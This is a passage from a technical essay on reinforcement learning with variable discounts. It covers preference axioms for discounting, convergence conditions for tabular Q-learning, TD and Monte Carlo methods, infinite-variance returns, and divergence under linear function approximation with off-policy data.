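Horizon continuity makes the left side tend to zero for every Ω. If the differences u(Ω) − u(π) span the whole space, then P_γ^k tends to zero and ρ(P_γ) < 1. This holds for every stationary policy, so every policy is contractive. With finitely many actions, the Bellman operator therefore converges.

Pitis assumes that the utility vectors span the space, and wrongly infers that their differences do too. Suppose every multiplier is 1, and a state s has two actions, with rewards 0 and 1, that both lead to an absorbing state with reward 0 and utility 1. The utility vectors (1, 1) and (2, 1) span the plane, but their differences are all multiples of (1, 0). All seven of Pitis's axioms hold, yet the spectral radius is 1. The assumption also depends on the arbitrary zero of the utility scale, because subtracting 1 from every utility gives (0, 0) and (1, 0),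 which don't span the plane.

The proof works if we assume that the differences span the space. The failure is also harmless in this example, because the agent has no choices left in the absorbing state, so its preferences don't determine the multiplier there. A reward of 0.5 and a multiplier of 0.5 represent the same preferences and reduce the spectral radius to 0.5.

### Why single factors may exceed one

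Horizon continuity restricts long products of multipliers but not individual ones. Meyer (1976) and Epstein (1983) had derived similar recursions in which no multiplier exceeds one. They started from preferences over whole trajectories and assumed that every trajectory has a utility within fixed bounds, which rules out any state–action pair with a multiplier above one. If such a pair had a nonzero reward, the rewards from repeating it forever would have no finite sum. If its reward were zero, putting more and more copies of it in front of another trajectory would multiply that trajectory's utility without limit.

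Pitis replies that some of these trajectories can't happen. A chess player can't make the same opening move on every turn, so there is no reason to require a utility for doing so.

Even a possible trajectory can have an infinite sum if its probability is zero. In one of Pitis's examples, an agent walks along a cliff for ever on a high, middle or low path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Each step on the high path has reward 25 and multiplier 1.2, but half the time the agent slips to the middle path, where its continuation is worth 80. If it tries to stay high, its utility satisfies

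U = 25 + 1.2 (0.5 U + 0.5 × 80),

so U = 182.5. The rewards along the trajectory that never slips have an infinite sum, but the agent slips eventually with probability one. The discounted transition matrix has an entry of only 0.6 for staying on the high path.

### An equivalent problem with a fixed discount

Pitis also shows that a problem with variable discounts can be replaced by one with any fixed discount γ below one. If U∗ is the optimal utility, the new reward is

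r̃(s,a) = U∗(s,a) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) U∗(s').

The transition probabilities stay the same. The new problem has the same optimal policy, the same optimal value in every state, and the same value for taking any one action and then acting optimally. Its Bellman operator contracts with factor γ.

Other policies can have different values. In the cliff walk without slips, staying on the high, middle and low paths has rewards 25, 0 and 10 and multipliers 0.5, 0.875 and 0.9, respectively. Jumping to the middle path has reward −2 and jumping to the low path −10, both with multiplier 0.9. The table compares the original utilities with the values in the new problem for γ = 0.9.

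| Plan | Original utility | Value with fixed discount 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low path for ever | 100 | 100 |
| From the middle, jump down at once | 80 | 80 |
| From the high path, jump down twice at once | 70 | 70 |
| Stay high for one step, then jump down twice | 60 | 60 |
| Stay high for two steps, then jump down twice | 55 | 51 |
| High path for ever | 50 | −30 |
| Middle path for ever | 0 | −20 |

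The new problem gives the right value after one mistake but not after two. It also reverses the order of the last two plans. Choosing another γ doesn't help, because the middle path is always worth exactly 10 more than the high path.

Pitis derives a formula for the discrepancy. For a plan that stays in one state, the true loss compared with the optimum is (1 − γ)/(1 − γ(s,a)) times the loss in the new problem. Staying high and staying in the middle both lose 100 in the new problem, but their true losses are 20 and 80, respectively. The conversion does not harm an agent that finds the optimal policy, but an agent that must choose between imperfect policies may pick the worse one.

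The conversion also doesn't help find the optimal policy, because the new rewards depend on U∗. The Hoffman–Veinott rescaling requires only the weight w and preserves the ranking of all policies from each state, but it changes the transition probabilities.

One also cannot tell from the conversion that a utility is spurious. In the hold-or-exit example, setting U∗ = 1 gives holding a new reward of 1 − γ. Holding for ever then has value 1, and value iteration converges to this value, although the original rewards sum to minus infinity.

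### Preferences over finite histories

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, rank lotteries over finite trajectories instead of prospects. They add one axiom to expected utility, memorylessness, which requires the ranking of two continuations not to depend on what came before. If t is a transition and τ is the trajectory that follows it, the axiom gives

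u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t) u(τ).

The multiplier m(t) is positive, has no upper limit and may depend on the next state, because the agent ranks continuations from a known next state.

They consider it simpler to rank trajectories than state–policy pairs, because finite trajectories are countable, whereas the set of state–policy pairs is large and continuous. Pitis objects to ranking trajectories because people often judge an outcome partly by what might have happened. For example, overtaking on a blind bend is a bad choice even when the driver arrives safely and the resulting trajectory is good.

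Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh define the utility of an infinite trajectory as the limit of the utilities of its first k steps. This rules out the spurious utility of 1 for always holding, since the first k steps have utility 1 − 2^k. They note that the limit may not exist, and they assume that every policy has a value when they prove that an optimal memoryless policy exists. This is weaker than requiring every policy to be contractive. For example, if holding had reward 0 and multiplier 2, always holding would have value 0 but spectral radius 2.

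They also show that a stronger axiom, additivity, forces every multiplier to equal one. Discounting can then come only from the probability that the process ends, and values are finite for every reward function only if every policy is proper.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask when maximising a sum of rewards can express every goal. Their additional axiom compares two finite histories A and B with the histories that result from putting the same step t in front of each. In terms of utility, it requires

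u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)].

Taking B to be the empty history, with utility zero, gives the recursion. The axiom itself stipulates that γ(t) lies between zero and one. Bowling and colleagues prove that without the upper limit it is equivalent to memorylessness, so the bound is an extra assumption. (The equivalence fails at γ(t) = 0, which makes the agent indifferent in advance between histories that it ranks differently afterwards.)

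To avoid infinite sums, Bowling and colleagues call one policy at least as good as another if its expected return over n steps is at least as high for every n beyond some point. This comparison works even when returns diverge. If holding has reward −1 and multiplier 1, its n-step return is −n, so exiting is better. The comparison also favours a policy with a higher average reward per step, because its total eventually becomes higher and stays higher.

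But the comparison can leave policies unranked. If one policy has n-step returns of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and another has 0.5 throughout, neither stays ahead. If every policy is contractive, the returns converge and the policy with the higher limit ranks higher, but two policies with the same limit may still overtake each other forever.

The table summarises the three approaches.

| Work | What the agent ranks | Allowed multiplier | Convergence | Holding for ever with multiplier 2 |
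|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitis | States paired with policies | Any positive number | Derived from horizon continuity and a spanning condition | Violates horizon continuity |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Finite trajectories | Any positive number | Assumed for the policies' values | Has no finite limit |
| Bowling and colleagues | Finite histories | From zero to one | Avoided by comparing n-step returns | Exceeds the bound on the multiplier |

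*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a newer set of axioms that also doesn't address convergence, because it applies to a fixed number of periods and takes the utility at the end as given.

### Is long-run discounting a requirement of rationality?

The hold-or-exit example is a good argument for horizon continuity. Without the axiom, an agent can prefer a plan that makes it worse off with every step, because of a utility that no finite part of the plan supports. Pitis also uses the axiom to show that if any optimal policy exists, a stationary one does. A policy that follows an optimal policy's first-step rule for k steps and then starts the optimal policy itself is also optimal, and horizon continuity extends this from k steps to infinitely many.

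Horizon continuity is a weaker axiom than the traditional assumption of impatience because it allows an agent to prefer later rewards for a while. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Koopmans assumed in 1960 that people prefer earlier rewards to equal later ones. Together with stationarity, this assumption gives a single discount factor strictly between zero and one.

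In the 2026 paper, Pitis gives a practical reason to want horizon continuity. His example is an agent that receives a bonus for random behaviour and chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value and β controls how strongly the agent favours better actions. In a single state, a safe action has reward 10 and multiplier 0.5, while a risky action has reward −25 and multiplier 2. Always choosing the safe action has value 20. But if β is below about 0.382, the agent chooses the risky action so often that its Bellman equation has no finite solution. Pitis proves that a unique solution exists for every positive β if every stationary policy is contractive. However, the policy of always choosing the risky action has spectral radius 2, so horizon continuity solves the problem only by excluding such actions, and a designer who faces one needs another solution.

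The main objection to treating the axiom as a requirement of rationality is that some reasonable goals violate it. For example, an agent might care only about its long-run average reward. Wherever these averages exist, they satisfy the recursion with reward 0 and multiplier 1, because one step never changes the average. If Π earns 1 per step and Ω earns 0, then following Π for k steps and then Ω has a long-run average of 0 for every k, but following Π forever has an average of 1. The agent therefore violates horizon continuity, but it isn't obviously irrational, since someone who maintains a bridge for all future users might have this goal.

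A related objection concerns fairness between generations. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) treats each time step as a generation with its own preferences about the whole future. If every generation has a positive weight and utilities are bounded, a finite number of early generations effectively decide for everyone. Pitis considers this a strong case against using dynamic consistency to settle long-term policy.

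Long-run discounting also doesn't prevent endless procrastination when dynamic consistency fails. In Pitis's example, an agent adds up two objectives. Playing has reward 0.5 with discount 0.5, and working has reward 0.3 with discount 0.9. Working for ever is worth 3.00, while playing once and then working for ever is worth 3.20. The agent therefore plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. But it faces the same choice every day, so it plays for ever, which is worth only 1.00. Each objective satisfies all seven axioms, and their sum satisfies horizon continuity, but the sum isn't dynamically consistent. Pitis proves that no fixed weighting can solve this in general when the discounts differ, so the weights must depend on the history.

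Giving every generation equal weight also has a drawback. In the same example, playing once and then working for ever benefits the first generation and harms no one, but the average over all generations stays at 3.00, so an agent that maximises this average has no reason to choose this change. Pitis cites earlier results showing that no ranking can both treat all generations equally and always favour a change that benefits someone and harms no one.

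Other critics question the expected utility axioms themselves. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single reward function can't express goals that can't be compared or can't be measured on a common scale. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for lexicographic objectives, where any gain on the first objective outweighs every gain on the second.

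## When do tabular learning algorithms converge?

Value iteration requires the transition probabilities and the discounts, but a learning algorithm has only the transitions it observes. The simplest learning algorithms are tabular and keep a separate number for each state or state–action pair. If every policy is contractive, the standard tabular algorithms converge even when some discounts exceed one. Sampling adds two difficulties: the estimates might grow without limit before the noise averages out, and sampled returns can have infinite variance.

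### Learning from one transition at a time

Suppose an agent in state s takes action a, receives reward R and moves to s' with discount γ. TD learning, which estimates the values of a fixed policy, then makes the update

v(s) ← v(s) + α [R + γ v(s') − v(s)].

The step size α lies between zero and one, and sets how far the estimate moves towards the target R + γ v(s'). Q-learning estimates Q∗(s,a), the expected return from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. Its update is

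Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [R + γ max_b Q(s',b) − Q(s,a)].

Averaging the target over possible transitions gives

(H Q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ P(s'|s,a) γ(s,a,s') max_b Q(s',b).

H is the Bellman operator for state–action pairs, and Q∗ is its fixed point. Each Q-learning update therefore moves an estimate towards H Q plus a random error with mean zero.

The learner must multiply the estimate for s' by the discount from the same transition. Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to a state of value 10 with discount 1 or a state of value 0 with discount 0. The expected discounted value is 5, but using the average discount of 0.5 on both transitions would give 2.5.

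### Step sizes, visits and a contraction

Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, analysed Q-learning as a case of stochastic approximation, a method for solving x = F(x) from noisy observations of F. His theorem for contractions has three main conditions:

1. For each state–action pair, the step sizes add up to infinity, but their squares have a bounded sum.
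2. Given the past, the random error has mean zero and a mean square of at most A + B‖Q‖², for some constants A and B.
3. H is a contraction in some weighted maximum norm.

The first condition, that the step sizes for each pair sum to infinity, requires the learner to update every pair infinitely often, since no step size exceeds one. A step size of 1/k on the k-th update of a pair satisfies this condition. The infinite sum lets an estimate move any distance from its initial value, and the bounded sum of squares makes the accumulated noise converge.

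The third condition holds if every policy is contractive. If each pair (s,a) has weight w(s), H contracts by the same argument as T and with the same factor, 1 − 1/W, where W is the largest entry of w.

Tsitsiklis first proves that the estimates stay bounded. When they are large, applying H reduces their weighted size by a fixed proportion, and the noise averages out before offsetting this reduction. Suppose that from some time onwards every weighted error is at most D. The expected targets then have weighted errors of at most (1 − 1/W) D. The influence of older estimates fades because the step sizes have an infinite sum, so the errors eventually stay below a level slightly above (1 − 1/W) D. Repeating the argument from this lower level shows that the errors converge to zero.

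Q-learning can converge without updating state-action pairs in turn or equally often. Watkins and Dayan proved convergence in 1992 for bounded rewards, assuming either a constant discount below one or that all policies are proper. Tsitsiklis allowed unbounded rewards with finite variance. His proof also covers learners that use past results to choose what to try next, which the earlier proof implicitly ruled out.

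Visiting every state infinitely often may require restarts. In the economic model with a temporary discount of 1.02, the process eventually leaves the high-discount state for good, so a single run, however long, updates that state only finitely many times.

### A single state with a reward of 1

Consider a state that always returns to itself with reward 1 and discount γ. The TD update is

v ← v + α (1 + γ v − v).

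If γ = 1, each update adds α to the estimate, so the estimate tends to infinity. If γ = 1.02, each update multiplies v + 50 by 1 + 0.02α, so the estimate grows exponentially when the step size is constant. The table shows the estimates for α = 0.1, starting from zero.

| Updates | γ = 0.98 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 | 10 | 11.1 |
| 1,000 | 43.2 | 100 | 319 |
| 5,000 | 50.0 | 500 | 1.09 million |

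Divergence is much harder to notice with a step size of 1/k. After a million updates, the three estimates are 12.5, 14.4 and 16.7. The first is slowly approaching its correct value of 50, while the other two have no limit, but a reader couldn't tell this from the estimates alone.

### Learning with discounts above one

The working paper *Temporal-Difference Learning with State-Action-Dependent Discounting* (Yeh, 2024) proves that Q-learning and two related algorithms converge in finite problems if every policy is contractive. It extends two earlier results. According to Yeh, Yoshida and colleagues proved that Q-learning converges when discounts depend on the state, and Sharma and colleagues proved that Q-learning and SARSA converge when discounts also depend on the action. Both groups required every discount to be strictly below one, which makes H a contraction in the ordinary maximum norm.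 Yeh uses a weighted norm instead, so individual discounts can exceed one.

The construction of the weights contains a sign error. Yeh takes the weights from a problem in which every step has reward −1. Maximising reward in that problem gives the smallest expected discounted number of steps instead of the largest, and the smallest counts already failed as weights for the three-state chain. With a reward of +1 per step, the construction gives w and the rest of the proof works. Using the weights (I − L)^{-1} 1 corrects a similar error in a second version, which is based on a dominating matrix L.

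Yeh's proof also requires each sampled discount to have finite variance. This holds automatically if the transition determines the discount, because there are finitely many transitions. If the discount is random even given the transition, finite variance is a separate assumption.

SARSA replaces the maximum in Q-learning's target with Q(s',a'), where a' is the action the agent actually takes next. It converges to Q∗ if the agent keeps trying every action but explores less and less. For example, the agent could choose a random action with probability c/n on its n-th visit to a state, for some c between zero and one. If the agent instead keeps choosing the action with the highest estimated value with probability 0.9 and the second-highest with probability 0.1, SARSA converges to the action values of that policy. To show that SARSA's estimates stay bounded, Yeh places them between the estimates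 of two versions of Q-learning, one with the maximum in its target and one with the minimum.

For SARSA, Yeh assumes that the agent keeps revisiting every state under every policy. This excludes the temporary-discount model unless the learner restarts it.

The third algorithm, double Q-learning, addresses the upward bias that comes from taking the maximum of several noisy estimates. The maximum is too high on average, and the error accumulates from step to step. If it were always too high by ε, the learned value of state s could be too high by as much as ε (w(s) − 1). The algorithm keeps two tables, A and B. To update A, it uses A to choose the best next action but takes that action's value from B. To update B, it swaps their roles. This removes the upward bias, although it can cause underestimates.

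Yeh proves convergence by showing that the difference between the two tables vanishes. The proof bounds the noise in this difference by the size of the difference, but this bound fails when both tables contain equally large numbers, because the difference is then zero while the noise is large. The proof therefore first needs to establish that the tables stay bounded, which follows from Tsitsiklis's boundedness theorem. If we treat the two tables as one long vector, the expected targets have a weighted size of at most 1 − 1/W times the vector's size, plus a constant, which is enough to apply the theorem.

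### Why boundedness is hard with improper policies

When some policies are improper, H may not be a contraction in any norm. For undiscounted shortest path problems, Tsitsiklis proves a second theorem, which requires H to preserve order, be continuous and have a single fixed point. Adding a positive constant to every estimate must also raise the result by no more than that constant. H meets all these requirements if the estimates for the final state are fixed at zero and the two Bertsekas–Tsitsiklis conditions hold: a proper policy exists, and every improper policy has value minus infinity from some state.

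The theorem also assumes that the estimates stay bounded, because its proof starts from an upper bound U and a lower bound on them. The estimates eventually fall below the midpoint of U and H U, which becomes the new upper bound. Repeating this step, and raising the lower bound in the same way, squeezes the estimates towards Q∗.

Under a contraction, the pull towards smaller values grows in proportion to the estimates, just as the noise can. With an improper policy, the pull can stay constant instead. In the one-state problem where staying costs c and exiting costs 1, an estimate for staying that is too high falls by only αc per update, however large it is. In larger problems with random transitions, the noise can still grow in proportion to the estimates, so a run of lucky transitions might raise the estimates and increase the noise without strengthening the downward pull.

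A general test for boundedness is inconclusive here. Borkar and Meyn (2000), in *The O.D.E. Method for Convergence of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning*, show that estimates stay bounded if an associated differential equation is stable at zero. The equation describes the average movement of very large estimates, for which the rewards are negligible. In the one-state problem, the equation for the value of staying is

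dx/dt = max{x, 0} − x.

The right-hand side is zero for every positive x. A solution that starts above zero therefore never returns to it, and the test fails.

Tsitsiklis gives two ways to avoid the problem. The first is to move the estimates back into a fixed bounded region whenever they become too large, which requires enough prior knowledge to choose a region that contains Q∗. The second is to assume that no reward or initial estimate is positive, so the estimates never rise above zero. To bound them from below, Tsitsiklis compares H with the operator H_π of a proper policy π. Since H_π Q ≤ H Q ≤ 0, H Q is no larger in magnitude than H_π Q. H_π is a contraction in a weighted norm, so the boundedness theorem applies. White's original three-state chain meets these conditions if the initial estimates are zero, because every step has reward −1.

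Tsitsiklis left open whether the two shortest-path conditions alone are enough for Q-learning to converge. Yu and Bertsekas (2012) proved that they are in *On Boundedness of Q-Learning Iterates for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*. They completed Tsitsiklis's convergence proof by showing that the estimates stay bounded with probability one, without forced resets or restrictions on the signs of the rewards. In *Q-learning and policy iteration algorithms for stochastic shortest path problems* (2012), they also developed convergent algorithms that combine Q-learning with policy iteration.

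Convergence can still be extraordinarily slow. Suppose the learner in the one-state problem already knows that exiting is worth −1, but starts with an estimate of 0 for staying. With a step size of 1/k, the estimate after k updates is

−c (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k)

until it falls below −1. This takes 12,367 updates for c = 0.1 and about 10⁴³ for c = 0.01. Value iteration needs 10 and 100 applications of T to reach −1. A constant step size of 0.1 takes about 100 and 1,000 updates, but a constant step size doesn't average out noise completely.

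If the reward for staying is noisy with mean zero, the improper policy no longer has value minus infinity, and the theorem does not apply. While the estimated value of staying is higher than that of exiting, each update only adds α times the noise to the estimate for staying. Because the squared step sizes have a finite sum, this estimate converges, but to a random number of at least −1.

The boundedness result doesn't extend to noncontractive policies with discounts above one. In the earlier example with a false fixed point of 206, the agent loses 1 per period and can choose to stay longer in the high-discount state. If Q-learning starts from an estimate of 300 for that state, its updates raise the estimate on average, and the estimates can grow without limit.

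### When sampled returns have infinite variance

Monte Carlo learning averages whole sampled returns instead of using an estimate of the next state's value. If no discount exceeds one and every policy is contractive, the returns have finite variance. Discounts above one can make the variance infinite even when the mean is moderate.

Suppose a single state gives reward 1 on every step, and each discount is independently 1.5 or 0.3 with equal chance. The mean discount is 0.9, so the expected return is 10. But the mean square of the discount is

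(1.5² + 0.3²)/2 = 1.17.

The square of the product of k discounts therefore has expected value 1.17^k, which grows without bound as k increases. The return is never less than this product, so the return's mean square is infinite.

Averages of independent returns still converge to 10 by the law of large numbers, but slowly. By Kesten's theorem on random products, the probability that a return exceeds x falls roughly like x^{−κ}, where κ solves E[γ^κ] = 1 and is about 1.5 here. The typical error of an average of n returns therefore shrinks like n^{−1/3} instead of the usual n^{−1/2}, so cutting the error tenfold takes about 1,000 times as many returns instead of 100.

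Truncating returns makes their variance finite but still large. The sum of the first 44 discounted rewards has mean 9.90 and standard deviation 212. Reducing the standard error of the average to 0.1 takes about 4.5 million such returns, or roughly 200 million steps.

TD learning works much better than averaging sampled returns. Its target is 1 + γ v, and the random part, (γ − 0.9) v, has variance 0.36 v². This satisfies Tsitsiklis's condition on the noise, so the estimate converges to 10. With a step size of 10/(k + 9), the estimate's standard deviation after k updates is about 60/√k for large k, which reaches 0.1 after about 360,000 updates. TD learning multiplies each new discount by an estimate that already averages over later discounts, whereas a sampled return multiplies the random discounts together before any averaging, so a few returns with long runs of 1.5 dominate the average.

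The step size still matters. With a constant step size α, the mean square of the factor multiplying the old estimate is 1 − 0.2α + 0.37α², which is below one only if α is less than about 0.54. At α = 1, each update replaces v with 1 + γ v, and the estimate eventually has the same distribution as a whole return, which has infinite variance. At α = 0.01, the estimate keeps fluctuating around 10 with a standard deviation of about 1.35.

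TD(λ) lies between one-step TD learning (λ = 0) and Monte Carlo (λ = 1). Its target is a weighted average of targets that use one sampled reward, two sampled rewards, and so on, and a larger λ gives more weight to the longer ones. *On the Convergence of Optimistic Policy Iteration for the Stochastic Shortest Path* (Chen, 2018) shows that if the one-step policy operator contracts with factor β, the TD(λ) operator contracts with factor (1 − λ)β/(1 − λβ). A larger λ therefore strengthens the contraction, but in the example it also increases the noise, because the mean square of successive products scales as (1.17λ²)^k. The table shows both effects when the current estimate is the correct value of 10.

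| λ | Contraction factor | Standard deviation of the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 7.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 12.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 26.2 |
| 0.92 | 0.42 | 60.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | infinite |

The variance becomes infinite once λ exceeds 1/√1.17, or about 0.925.

To check whether returns under a general policy have finite variance, we replace each entry of P_γ with the transition probability times the mean of the squared discount. If the new matrix has a spectral radius below one, returns have finite variance for all bounded rewards. If the spectral radius is one or more and every reward is at least some fixed positive amount, the variance is infinite from some starting state. In the model with a temporary discount of 1.02, finite variance requires 1.02² p < 1, or p below about 0.961. At p = 0.97, returns from the high state have a finite mean but infinite variance.

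### Monte Carlo learning with a changing policy

To find a good policy, a Monte Carlo learner must also improve its policy while it learns. Optimistic policy iteration simulates one return from each state, moves the estimates towards these returns, and then immediately switches to the policy that maximises the one-step update. Its target is the value of the current policy, which can jump when a small change in the estimates changes which action looks best, so the usual contraction proof doesn't apply.

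Chen proves that the method converges for every λ from zero to one in shortest path problems where every policy is proper. Sampled returns then have bounded mean squares, because the chance that a run is still going falls geometrically. The proof shows that v − T v eventually has no entry much above zero. The value of the policy chosen from v is then at least T v − ε in every state, so the estimates do almost as well as value iteration. They can't stay above v∗, because no policy's value exceeds it.

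Liu (2020), in *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning with Monte Carlo Exploring Starts*, proves a similar result and examines the effect of updating some states more often than others. Liu's simulations use two states and a constant discount, with a reward of −1 for staying put and 0 for moving to the other state. When both states shared a step size that shrank with the total number of updates, the estimates converged only if the learner chose the two states equally often. Liu proves that giving each state its own step size of 1/n, where n is the number of updates to that state, restores convergence. Q-learning does not require the learner to update different state-action pairs equally often.

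A more basic problem is that a simulation under an improper policy may never end. In the one-state problem with a small cost c of staying, a starting estimate of zero makes staying look best, so the first simulation runs forever. Q-learning avoids this because it needs only one transition per update. Liu avoids it by ending the process with a small probability p at every step. He shows that under the two shortest-path conditions, if p is small enough, an optimal policy for the changed problem is also optimal for the original. As with an artificial discount, p must be below c in the one-state problem, so a simulation in which the agent stays lasts more than 1/c steps on average.

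Liu claims in the proof that all eigenvalues of an improper policy's matrix, except the eigenvalue one, have absolute value below one. This is false for a policy that alternates between two states, because its matrix also has the eigenvalue −1. The conclusion still holds, since the proof only requires the corresponding sums to stay bounded as p tends to zero, and they do.

### What replaces 1/(1 − γ) in convergence rates

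Without noise, updating all pairs at once with step size α multiplies the weighted error by at most 1 − α/W. A step size of 1/k then gives an error bound that shrinks only like k^{−1/W}. For a single state with a constant discount of 0.9, W is 10, and reducing the error tenfold takes about five billion updates. A step size of 20/(k + 19) does so in 40 updates. The numerator should therefore be at least comparable to W, which replaces the 1/(1 − γ) of the constant-discount case.

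Yeh expresses the bounds with 1/(1 − ρ(L)) instead, where L is a dominating matrix whose graph connects every state to every other. If no reward exceeds R in absolute value, the weighted size of Q∗ is at most the weighted size of R divided by 1 − ρ(L). If the current estimates satisfy this bound, so do the expected estimates after the next update. Yeh gives a geometric rate for value iteration but none for Q-learning. ρ(L) may exceed one even when every policy is contractive, so the bound in terms of W applies more widely.

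Tsitsiklis points out that Q-learning uses each observation only once, and that methods that first estimate the transition probabilities can be much faster. In the example with discounts of 1.5 and 0.3, averaging the first k observed discounts to get m and then solving v = 1 + m v also gives an error of about 60/√k, without having to choose a step size. But with only 100 observations, there is a 4% chance that m is above one, and then the estimated problem has no finite value.

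Natural policy gradient adjusts a policy's action probabilities directly. The agent chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(θ(s,a)). In round k, the method adds α_k Q_k(s,a) to θ(s,a), where Q_k gives the action values of the current policy. *Natural Policy Gradient as Doubly Smoothed Policy Iteration* (Nanda and Chen, May 2026) shows that this is policy iteration with two changes. It uses a weighted average of the action values from all rounds so far, and it replaces the best action with a smoothed choice.

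Let β be the weight of the latest round in this average. With a constant discount γ, a constant β and rewards between zero and one, the largest gap between the policy's value and the optimum after k rounds is at most

(1 − (1 − γ)β)^{k−1} (γ × initial gap + 1).

The number of rounds needed for an accuracy of ε therefore grows like 1/(1 − γ) times the logarithm of 1/((1 − γ)ε). Keeping β constant requires the step sizes α_k to grow geometrically. For β = 0.5, they must double every round after the second, and the error factor at γ = 0.9 is 0.95 per round. With constant α_k, the method still converges, but this bound doesn't apply. Each round uses the exact action values of the current policy, so the bound excludes the samples needed to estimate them.

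Nanda and Chen report similar geometric convergence for stochastic shortest path problems. When every policy is proper, the Hoffman–Veinott rescaling suggests the form of the rate. It turns the problem into one with constant discount 1 − 1/W, so the convergence factor becomes 1 − β/W, or about 0.976 for the three-state chain with discounted left moves and β = 0.5. Rescaling also divides the action values in state s by w(s), so this derivation applies to a version of the method that takes smaller steps in states with larger weights.

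The one-state problem has no finite W, but natural policy gradient still converges there. Its error is c times the odds of staying (the probability of staying divided by the probability of exiting). If the agent starts by choosing each action with probability 0.5, each round multiplies these odds by a factor between e^{−2αc} and e^{−αc}. For c = 0.001 and a constant α = 1, reducing the error a thousandfold takes several thousand rounds. If α starts at 1 and doubles every round, 13 rounds are enough.

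## Why can learning diverge although the operator contracts?

When every policy is contractive, a tabular learner can update some states more often than others and still reach the correct values. Most practical problems have too many states for a table, so the learner computes its estimates from a smaller number of parameters. An update at one state then changes the estimates at other states, and the proportion of updates at each state can determine whether learning converges.

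### The projected Bellman equation

In linear function approximation, the designer describes each state s by a short list of numbers, its features x(s). The learner keeps one parameter for each feature and estimates the value of s as x(s)·θ, the sum of the features multiplied by their parameters. After a transition from s to s' with reward R and discount γ, TD learning makes the update

θ ← θ + α [R + γ x(s')·θ − x(s)·θ] x(s).

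A table is the special case in which each state has a feature that equals 1 there and 0 everywhere else.

Let d(s) be the share of updates that take place at s, let D be the diagonal matrix of these shares, and let X be the matrix whose rows are the features of each state. On average, an update changes θ by α(b − Aθ), where

A = Xᵀ D (I − P_γ) X and b = Xᵀ D r_π.

If A is positive definite, meaning that y·Ay > 0 for every nonzero y, the average update converges to the solution of Aθ = b for any small enough step size. If A has an eigenvalue with a negative real part, the average update moves θ away from the solution, however small the step size is.

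The equation Aθ = b has another form. Applying T_π to a set of estimates usually produces values that no choice of θ can represent. Let Π replace any vector of values with the closest one that the features can represent, measuring distance by

‖v‖_d = √(Σ d(s) v(s)²).

Then Aθ = b is equivalent to v = Π T_π v with v = Xθ, which is the projected Bellman equation.

The projection Π never increases distances in the norm ‖·‖_d, so Π T_π contracts in that norm if T_π does. But the contraction results in the earlier sections use maximum norms, and Π can increase distances in those. Suppose a single feature equals 1 in one state and 2 in another, and the two states receive 90% and 10% of the updates. Π then maps (1, 0) to about (0.69, 1.38), which raises the largest entry from 1 to 1.38. We therefore need to know whether T_π contracts in a norm that depends on how often the learner updates each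 state.

### Two states and one parameter

Suppose state 1 leads to state 2 with discount 1, and state 2 leads back to state 1 with discount 0. Every reward is zero, so both values are zero. Since P_γ² = 0, applying the exact policy operator twice to any initial guess gives these values.

Give the states the features 1 and 2, so that their estimates are θ and 2θ. The correct values correspond to θ = 0, so the features can represent them exactly. An update at state 1 has target 2θ and changes θ to (1 + α)θ. An update at state 2 has target 0 and changes θ to (1 − 4α)θ. On average,

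A = 4 d(2) − d(1),

so TD diverges if it updates state 1 more than four times as often as state 2. The projected operator has the same threshold. T_π turns (θ, 2θ) into (2θ, 0), and projecting the result multiplies the original θ by 2d(1)/(d(1) + 4d(2)). This factor is 0.4 when the shares are equal and 1.38 when state 1 has 90% of the updates.

When the target policy, whose values the learner wants, also generates the data, the agent visits the two states equally often and TD converges. Off-policy data can upset this balance. Suppose state 1 has another action that keeps the agent there. The target policy never takes it, but the behaviour policy, which now generates the data, moves on with probability only 0.1. To correct for this, off-policy TD multiplies each update by the importance ratio, which is the action's probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour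 policy. The ratio is 10 for moving on and 0 for staying.

Each round from state 1 to state 2 and back now multiplies θ by (1 + 10α)(1 − 4α). With α = 0.01, this is 1.056, so an error in θ grows about 230-fold in 100 rounds. Reducing α slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015) explain such problems intuitively in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning*. Raising θ to increase the estimate for state 1 also increases the estimate for state 2, which raises the next target for state 1. In on-policy learning, where the target policy generates the data, the agent must then leave state 2, and the update there lowers θ again. Off-policy data may give these corrections too little weight.

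Variable discounting isn't the cause. In the example that Sutton and colleagues use, the target policy stays in state 2 forever, and the discount is 0.9 throughout. The behaviour policy visits both states equally often, and A = −0.2. If both discounts equal γ in this version, then

A = (1 − 2γ) d(1) + 4(1 − γ) d(2).

TD diverges when state 1 receives more than a third of the updates at γ = 0.9, or more than about 4% at γ = 0.99. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) assigns 99% of the updates to state 1 at γ = 0.99, which makes A about −0.97. Setting the discount to zero on leaving state 2 makes the example more stable, because the correction at state 2 no longer depends on the inflated estimate for the next state.

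*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* recounts the best-known example of this failure. In 1995, Baird showed that Q-learning with linear features can diverge on six states, five of which lead to the sixth under the target policy. Baird sampled the states uniformly, and the parameters grew without bound. Sutton and Barto later gave the name "deadly triad" to the combination of function approximation, off-policy data and bootstrapping, which means updating an estimate towards a target that contains another estimate.

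### White's contraction claim

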